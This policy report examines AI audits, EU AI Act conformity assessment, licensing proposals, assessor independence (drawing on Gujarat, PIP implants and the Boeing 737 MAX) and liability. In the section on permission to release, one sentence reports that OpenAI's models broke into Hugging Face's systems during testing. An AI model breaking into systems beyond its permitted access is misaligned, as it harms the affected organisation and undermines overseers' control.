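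Another reply is that people will develop standards once companies have to buy audits, and the 2028 start date gives them some time. AEF-1 already sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. But it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, all of which an auditor might need to assess internal controls. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body. The companies have the relevant expertise, but they would be helping to write the rules for their own audits.

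The lack of standards seems a better argument for starting with modest audits than for having none. The act's penalties are small and mostly concern publication and the company's own promises. The objection would be stronger if the act imposed large penalties for failing to meet a vague technical standard.

### Why California and New York dropped their audits

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's current frontier AI law, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause in September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. New York's legislature also removed the RAISE Act's original audit requirement before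 passing the bill in June 2025.

The reasons for these changes aren't given in the final laws and have to be partly inferred. TechCrunch reported at the time that technology companies had fought similar requirements as too burdensome. After the 2024 veto, California's sponsors also had good reason to drop a disputed clause if that made the governor more likely to sign. In 2025 there were few qualified auditors and no agreed audit method, which made the companies' objection more persuasive.

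Illinois had an easier task a year later, because large developers already had to publish frameworks in California and would soon have to in New York. The Illinois audit requirement mostly added a check on documents that companies were writing anyway. The bill also had the support of AVERI, which, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), launched only in January 2026, after the other two states had dropped their audit clauses.

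## Certification and permission to release

An Illinois auditor can report that a company broke its own safety rules, but the company can still release its next model. Other laws tie the check more closely to the release through four different actions, all of which people often call "certification".

| Act | Who performs it | What it establishes | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
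| Declaration | The designer | The designer takes responsibility for compliance | Only if the designer won't sign |
| Certificate | An outside assessor | The system or organisation met the requirements when the assessor looked | Yes, if the law requires a certificate |
| Registration | The designer, with an authority | The authority knows the system exists and who is behind it | Not if the entry is complete |
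| Licence | An authority | An official has agreed to the release | Yes |

Under the EU's AI Act, a software firm that makes a hiring tool must register the tool and sign a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements. The firm doesn't need an outside certificate or official approval before selling it.

### How the hiring tool gets its CE marking

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended act, Article 43 assigns hiring tools to "internal control", an Annex VI procedure that the software firm carries out alone. The firm checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool itself complies. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring after the sale match the documentation.

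The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and adds the CE marking. By signing, it assumes responsibility for compliance.

The same procedure covers AI used in education, credit scoring, border control and most other listed purposes. According to the preamble to the original 2024 act, outside assessment should be limited at first because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety, where the risks are different. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools through a delegated act, without a full new law. It would have to consider how well internal control was working and whether there were enough assessors.

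Under internal control, the firm must assemble its evidence before the sale, and an authority can ask for that evidence later. But if the firm finds that replacing a German name with a Turkish one makes 2% of applicants lose their place on the shortlist, its own employees decide whether that is acceptable, even though the firm wants to launch the product.

If an outside organization, called a notified body, took part in assessing a system, its identification number must follow the letters in the CE marking. The hiring tool's marking will have no number, but few employers are likely to know this means that no outside organization took part.

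The firm must also enter the tool in an EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a brief description of the data and logic the tool uses, the instructions and a copy of the declaration, but not the test records. A city council that uses the tool has to register that use, but a private employer doesn't. The council's registration includes a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could therefore look up whether the council used the tool, but would have to rely on a private employer to tell her whether it did.

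Designers who decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk must register it too, with a short summary of their reasons. This at least gives authorities a list of the companies that have exempted themselves.

### When an outside body must assess the system

Different rules apply to biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd or infer emotions from their faces. A designer that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the designer has followed them only in part, it must use a notified body. When standards are late, a face recognition company therefore can't choose internal control, while the hiring firm can still assess itself but has less guidance on how to do it.

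Under Annex VII, the company applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another. This stops it from applying to several and keeping the most lenient decision. The body assesses the company's quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation of each AI system.

Where relevant, the body gets full access to the data used for training and testing. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and explained why it needs to.

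Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that leaving the model until last suits an ordinary check for bias, but not an audit of a company that may be cheating.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the company has to retrain it before applying again. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits, and the company must let the auditors into the places where it designs and tests its systems.

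A certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for AI in a regulated product. The body can renew it for up to the same period after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline.

Sometimes a public authority does the notified body's work. A market surveillance authority assesses biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation also makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. These can include a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

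In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or to people's lives, an authority can allow a system to be used while the assessment is still under way. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, the police can start using a system before asking for permission. If the authority then refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results, though they will probably still remember whom the system identified.

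There may not be enough notified bodies. In July 2026, Germany's upper house had only just cleared the country's law to implement the act. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reprints a statement in which the association of German TÜV inspection companies called for the country to build its designation process quickly. Those companies would like to do the assessments, but certification can't remain a condition of sale for long if nobody can issue certificates.

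As a stopgap, bodies already designated under certain product laws can assess the AI in those products if they meet some further conditions. The amending regulation's preamble gives them this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But the rules for AI in regulated products don't apply until August 2028, so if the power lapses after 18 months, it will end six months before any manufacturer is required to have its AI assessed.

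### AI inside regulated products

Lifts and medical devices already have to meet safety rules. The AI Act adds its requirements to the existing procedure to avoid creating a second one. It also allows a notified body to see data, demand tests and, as a last resort, examine the model.

The July amendment clarified that a manufacturer doesn't have to use a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law covering the product lets manufacturers assess themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so. But they must also follow harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a system is both part of such a product and on the list of sensitive purposes, the product's procedure applies.

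*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reliance on product law neglects risks specific to AI. A safety component counts as high-risk only if the law on the product already requires an outside assessment, and legislators mostly wrote those laws with other hazards in mind. The July amendment kept this test. The paper's four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of private assessors and would have more work if more products needed outside assessment, but their objection is sound.

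Jacobs and colleagues also question whether the existing procedures suit AI. Most EU product laws use procedures from a set of eight standard modules, which differ in how much an outsider is involved. Some modules mainly check whether each manufactured item matches an approved design. This matters for lift brakes because one badly made brake can kill someone. But copies of a program are identical, so the main danger is that the approved design will behave badly in a situation nobody tested.

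Cars are on a separate list of products, and the AI Act provides no conformity assessment for the AI in them. The EU plans to add matching requirements to the laws that cover the products on that list.

### What following a standard proves

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's vague words, such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", into requirements an engineer can check. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and their expert committees draft and approve it. The Commission says it then reviews the text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if the text accurately reflects the law.

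The citation creates the presumption of conformity. If the software firm follows a cited standard on data quality, an authority must presume that the tool meets the legal requirements that standard covers. The authority can still try to prove otherwise. The firm can also ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but it must then justify its method.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed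 drafts.

A year later, there was one harmonised standard. EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology policy, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg, lists the drafts that were unfinished in July. They cover:

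- risk management
- bias, and the quality of datasets
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment itself

European Parliament Research still described the rest as under development in late October.

EN 18286, the one finished standard, may have less legal force than its citation suggests. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements for the AI system in Articles 8 to 15, but EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17. Read literally, Article 40 gives a firm no presumption that it meets that duty, though the Commission evidently thought the standard worth citing. In any case, a firm that follows EN 18286 can't presume that its tool is accurate or unbiased.

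The Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same effect as standards, if the standards organisations miss their deadline and no standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. It can also do this if a standard doesn't adequately address fundamental rights and no suitable one is on its way.

How much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool is partly a political question, so it matters who sits on the committees. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings more easily than charities can. But the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of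 EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Makers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow, and by October the Commission hadn't requested any. It refers these makers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Why a certified company can sell a bad product

The software firm might advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn one, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, monitor the results and correct problems. An outside certifier checks whether it does these things. Such certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

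The certifier assesses how the organisation works and sets no limit on how often a product may fail. A firm's management system may be working as intended even though its hiring tool is biased, if the firm follows its procedure for testing bias, records the poor result and plans to improve it next year.

The certifier may not have looked at the hiring tool, because it examines only a sample of the company's work. If the firm has 20 AI products and the certifier chooses four at random, there is an 80% chance that it leaves out the hiring tool. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, so a buyer should read its stated scope.

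Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product conforms. The EU AI Act also separates approval of the management system from approval of the product. For biometric systems, a notified body has to approve the quality management system and then issue a separate certificate for the AI system's technical documentation.

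A management certificate still gives an employer some useful information, because a company with no procedure for handling complaints probably won't notice that its tool has started to reject good applicants. A product test from last spring wouldn't reveal the change either. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, so the certificate creates no presumption that either the company or its tool complies with the AI Act.

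### Approving changes in advance

Software companies update their products often. If a company replaced the model inside a certified biometric system every six months, a four-year certificate would have to cover eight models. Annex VII requires the company to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

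Regulators can avoid some of this work by approving a plan for changes at the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to clear or approve many medical devices before sale, calls this a predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorised such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI two years later. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make
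- a protocol for making and testing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and wants to retrain it for new makes of scanner. Its protocol might require a test on 2,000 scans not used in its development, and forbid release under the plan of any version that catches fewer than 90% of strokes. If the retrained version catches 92%, the company can release it without returning to the FDA. Using the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

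If the plan only required each version to be within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could reduce the share of strokes caught from 95% to 85% without breaking any rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA reviewed would prevent this.

The EU has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the technical documentation describes the planned changes. For a biometric system with a certificate, a notified body will have read the plan. But the software firm approves its own plan for the hiring tool, and has an incentive to describe the changes so broadly that almost any update fits.

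Neither arrangement deals well with changes that somebody else makes. The software firm can't describe the effects of a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. It could negotiate the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one, if the supplier is willing to keep the old one running.

### Who could refuse a release

China's rules on generative AI require services offered to the public that can sway opinion to complete a "filing", which works much more like a licence than a registration. The company submits its security assessment, including its results on the question banks, to the provincial office of the internet regulator. Officials there can put questions to the service themselves before passing the file to the national regulator. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the general public only after receiving approval, on 31 August 2023. By the end of 2024, the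 regulator had accepted 302 services. Products that only call an already approved model can usually register locally instead.

The EU doesn't require permission to release a general-purpose model. However, since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

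American opinion on licensing has changed more than once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, and that the federal government later opposed even states' attempts to regulate AI. Now several members of Congress want the government to be able to stop the release of a model.

The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the announced version would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. That version would also take precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

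Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, has since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

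Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give officials much less power. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that clause.

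| Regime or proposal | If officials do nothing | Who can stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's filing system | The service stays closed to the public | Internet regulator | In force |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The release goes ahead | European Commission | In force |
| MONITOR Act | The release waits | Federal regulator | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | The release goes ahead | Federal regulator | Bill |
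| SAFE AI Act | The release probably goes ahead | Federal regulator | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | The release goes ahead | A court, at the government's request | Draft under revision |

The default when officials do nothing may matter more than the wording of their powers, because an understaffed regulator will often do nothing. A shortage of evaluators would delay companies under the MONITOR Act but let untested models through under the other American proposals.

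A court hearing would protect Anthropic and its rivals from an arbitrary ban. But anyone seeking a ban would find it difficult to meet the "imminent" standard for a model that nobody outside its developer has used, and the developer would hold much of the evidence.

### Should release need permission?

Drug regulation offers some evidence on both sides. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The law then let an application take effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, kept objecting that the evidence of safety was inadequate. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, very few of them American.

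In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had since fallen by more than half, without a clear improvement in their quality. Other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. Still, officials have a reason to be too cautious, because patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than those harmed by one. Officials who approve AI models would have the same reason to delay a model that could help doctors or scientists.

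Prior approval is most attractive when a mistake can't be undone. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a hiring tool, and rejected applicants can seek a new decision or compensation, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Prior approval also protects a careful company from losing business to a rival that would skip testing, since both must wait for approval before release.

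The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025, so regulators can clearly approve AI before release. But most of those devices do one narrow job, and the FDA cleared most of them as substantially equivalent to an existing device. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, and there is no agreed level of risk at which an official should refuse it. Without an agreed threshold, a licensing authority could be too lenient towards large companies or use its power for political ends. China's filing system already screens for political content.

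A requirement that applies only at release can also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, before a regulator would have decided whether to allow the models' release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the government suspend development as well as deployment.

Officials also need enough staff to carry out the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make release depend on an assessment overseen by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. It concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If five companies each released six models a year, and each assessment took 24 person-months, as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI did, the work would occupy 60 people full time. The EU's AI Office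 has 40 people working on AI safety. A government could afford this, especially if minor updates didn't need a full assessment, but it would have to hire the staff before the law took effect.

There may be thousands of AI hiring tools, many from small firms, and waiting for approval could keep improved versions off the market for months. Outside assessment of a random sample, or of the most widely used tools, would probably find more bias for the same money than licensing every tool.

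Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer private assessors to fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that AI moves too fast for legislators to "write the perfect rules". He wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A government team also wouldn't have to win business from the companies whose releases it might refuse.

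## Who pays and supervises the assessor

Private assessors usually have to win business from the companies they assess. A company that needs an EU certificate chooses its own notified body, and under the Illinois frontier law the developer hires and pays its auditor. Critics argue that an assessor will be lenient if its client can replace it.

### Why an assessor might be lenient

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a software firm that would normally stay for five more years. An unfavourable report has a 50% chance of driving the firm away, so writing one would cost the auditor $500,000 on average. If a false favourable report came to light, the auditor would lose $5 million of other business. A purely selfish auditor would write the false report if the chance of exposure was below 10%.

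A board that fears a lawsuit may pay for a harsh private report. But when the law requires an audit and a regulator reads the result, many companies want the cheapest report that keeps them out of trouble.

A single client can be worth a lot of money to an auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. Andersen would therefore have risked losing $52 million a year if it had disputed Enron's accounts.

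There is also evidence that assessors respond to such incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Psychologists have argued that people can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so leniency needn't be deliberate.

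The risk of losing its reputation doesn't always make an auditor reliable, even though a report is worthless if nobody believes it. Andersen's audits of Enron were unreliable, and the scandal practically put the firm out of business, which cost it far more than Enron had paid in fees. Bad audits often come to light only after a client collapses, and the partner who looks after a large client may gain from leniency that later ruins the whole firm.

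### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

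The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory pays about $480 on average | A central pool pays about $900 |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
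| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from $700 for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors had evidently made up numbers that would pass without looking suspicious.

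Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the usual auditors' reports than the engineers found. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. This is strong evidence that the reports changed because of the incentives, not because more honest auditors had joined.

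Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

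The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Some of the changes probably work only in combination. For example, paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't stop factories from picking lenient ones if they could still choose their auditors.

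### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and a central pool could work much the same way for AI, since they stop the client from rewarding a favorable report. Rechecks and pay for accuracy are harder to copy because somebody has to know the right answer. This is easier in pollution audits, where two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar results and the law sets how much pollution is too much.

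Some AI tests come close to this. Suppose an auditor runs 300 pairs of job applications through a hiring tool, changing only the names, and a second tester does the same with fresh pairs. If the true failure rate is 2%, one could easily find four failures and the other nine by chance. Over 50 such rechecks, most of these chance differences would cancel out, so an auditor who averaged two fewer failures than the second testers would look careless or dishonest.

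No such measure exists for an audit of an entire AI developer, and an auditor paid for agreeing with a second auditor would try to guess what the second would write. The second auditor could still check simpler facts, such as whether the first had interviewed the people named in the report and whether the report matched the company's test records.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and 42 audit firms in the first year. With only five frontier AI companies, rechecking 20% would cover one company a year. Assigning auditors at random could send specialists in biological weapons to examine a company's defences against hackers.

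Honest reports reduce harm only if somebody acts on them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. AI companies may react less to an honest audit if the worst they expect is a small fine. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body's approval to sell breast implants in the EU. It hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. But from late 2002, PIP filled many implants with industrial silicone that wasn't approved for use in the human body.

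PIP knew when TÜV's auditors were coming. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, described how the company switched to the approved gel before each visit and hid all signs of the other gel. TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

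TÜV could have discovered the fraud much earlier from PIP's records. The company had hidden its purchases of industrial gel but hadn't falsified its records of buying the approved gel. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

The patients had no contract with TÜV, so the courts had to decide what it owed them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that the body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine implants or read business records. It must act if evidence suggests that an implant might not comply, and national law determines whether it must compensate patients if it fails to act.

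In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof held that patients couldn't rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV, because PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, not to protect patients. But the law on certification did aim to protect them, so they could still sue TÜV for breaking it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether TÜV had done so.

In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others whose documents didn't establish that they had the certified model. The Cour de cassation later upheld the finding that TÜV had been negligent, since the missing purchases were an obvious reason for a surprise visit. It overturned the order to compensate the victims because the appeal court had blamed TÜV for certified implants from April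 2001 onwards, a date before the fraud began. A court in Lyon had to reconsider that part. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further French rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable.

The courts faulted TÜV for what it overlooked and didn't need to decide whether it was trying to keep PIP as a client. Announced visits and a narrow view of its duties could explain the failure without favouritism. A randomly assigned auditor could also have missed the fraud if PIP had known when the visit was coming.

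EU rules now require surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, but the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies doesn't mention them. A dishonest AI company could swap models far more easily than PIP swapped gels. An auditor could check for a swap by comparing the model it tested with records of the one customers used, much as TÜV could have compared gel purchases with the number of implants.

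### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the company's 737 MAX airliner. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate such work, so selected Boeing engineers represented the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. The plane's flight control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it did so before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

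Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, and 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" while 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020. Most respondents reported no pressure, and the figures don't show how often pressure changed a decision. The results are still alarming, because the system relied on these people to put the regulator's interests before their employer's.

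The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency.

The regulator also failed. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) summarises the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but Congress passed reforms with support from both parties that December. The new law bars Boeing's managers from interfering with the representatives' work and gives the FAA a say in choosing them.

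When designers assess their own systems under the EU's AI Act, their employees may face similar pressure before a launch, and they don't even formally represent a regulator.

### The AI assessors of 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialists in assessing frontier AI probably numbered only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's eight founding members were all in the United States or Britain.

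This makes it hard to avoid depending on one client. The six people whom Apollo agreed to send to OpenAI in November would have been at least 30% of its staff in January. Many private assessors also specialise, for instance in deception or biological risks, so a company may have only one or two suitable assessors to choose from.

Assessors get most of their money from philanthropists and the companies they assess. Donors can make an assessor less dependent on fees, but they have interests too and can stop giving. AVERI, which promotes audits but doesn't conduct them, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors included an AI insurance company and some employees of frontier AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

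Even an assessor that takes no money from a company may need its goodwill. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to future models depends on good relations with developers, which could tempt assessors to soften their criticism. Changing who pays wouldn't solve this unless the law also guaranteed access.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it is meant to fix | Main cost or weakness |
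| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on other financial ties | Leniency to win consulting work or protect investments | Excludes some experts; the audit fee remains |
| Rotation | Overly close relationships | Each new assessor has to learn how the company works |
| Licences | Incompetent or dishonest assessors | Fewer assessors and higher prices |
| Pooled funding | The client's power over payment | Somebody must set the fees and choose the assessors |
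| Auditor of auditors | Low risk of exposure | Needs scarce experts of its own |
| State assessors | The need to win clients | Large public staff; political pressure |

After Enron, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited. At Enron, a complete ban on consulting would have removed $27 million of Andersen's fees but left $25 million. A ban on financial ties also does little about the prospect of a future job at the audited company. Kahn reports that AI companies often lure away the people qualified to audit them. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. That could discourage people from becoming auditors, since it would delay a move to an AI company that may pay them much more.

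Gujarat already rotated and licensed its auditors before the experiment. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and each team had to renew its certification every two years. The regulator could also withdraw certification for false reports. Auditors still falsified their readings, so these rules are not enough when hardly anyone checks their work. Rotation could even do harm in frontier AI if the only suitable replacement is a weaker assessor.

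Pooled funding deals more directly with the problem. Suppose five frontier companies each had a $1 million audit every year, and a second team repeated one of the audits in full. The total would be $6 million, or $1.2 million per company. That is 0.24% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest companies. Deciding who should run the pool is harder, because companies could lobby its managers for low fees or friendly assessors.

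Insurers could pay instead. They have good reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has little interest in harms its policies don't cover, such as a biased ranking that nobody takes to court. Brundage and colleagues discuss these options but don't recommend one, because there is too little evidence on how well they work.

A body that inspects auditors can make false reports more likely to be exposed without changing who pays the auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created one for auditors of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from these audits. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of exposure would make a false report cost the auditor $1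 million on average, twice what the auditor would gain from it.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. Its inspections have repeatedly found that auditors were not careful enough about details or merely ticked boxes. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after current and former PCAOB employees gave some of its staff secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The board also depends on political support. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision.

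Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the EU, national authorities already designate and monitor notified bodies, and can suspend or withdraw their designation. Notified bodies must also tell each other when they refuse to approve a company's quality system. This makes it harder for a rejected company to quietly try another body, but doesn't stop a company from choosing one known to be lenient.

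State assessors don't need to win clients, but they can still give in to a company, as the FAA shows. They can also be expensive. In 2019, the FAA's acting head estimated that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so the government would need a much smaller staff, though it would have to compete with those companies for experts.

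A cheaper option is to leave most audits to private firms and have government staff repeat a few without warning. If the results often differed, the government could send its own assessors more often.

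## Who pays for harm, and what a certificate changes

Even an honest assessor will sometimes approve a system that later hurts someone. The victim then has to work out whom to sue and what to prove, and the company may argue that the assessor's approval should protect it.

### Negligence, defects and shared blame

Liability law developed largely around physical injuries, so it is hard to apply to a rejected job applicant. Suppose instead that a software firm builds a program on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to hospitals to look for strokes in brain scans. The program misses a patient's stroke, the doctor trusts the result, and the patient's losses come to €900,000.

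Under negligence, the patient must show that a defendant took less care than it reasonably should have, and that this caused her injury. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and any firm knows its program will miss some strokes. So the firm can't defend itself by saying that nobody predicted this particular error. But the patient also has to show what a careful firm would have done differently, and most of the evidence is in the firm's files.

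Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that the program was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the firm was careless. The firm still doesn't have to pay for every error. Human radiologists miss strokes too, and a program that does better than they do may be as safe as anyone can expect. But a program that fails on most scans from one common make of scanner is probably defective.

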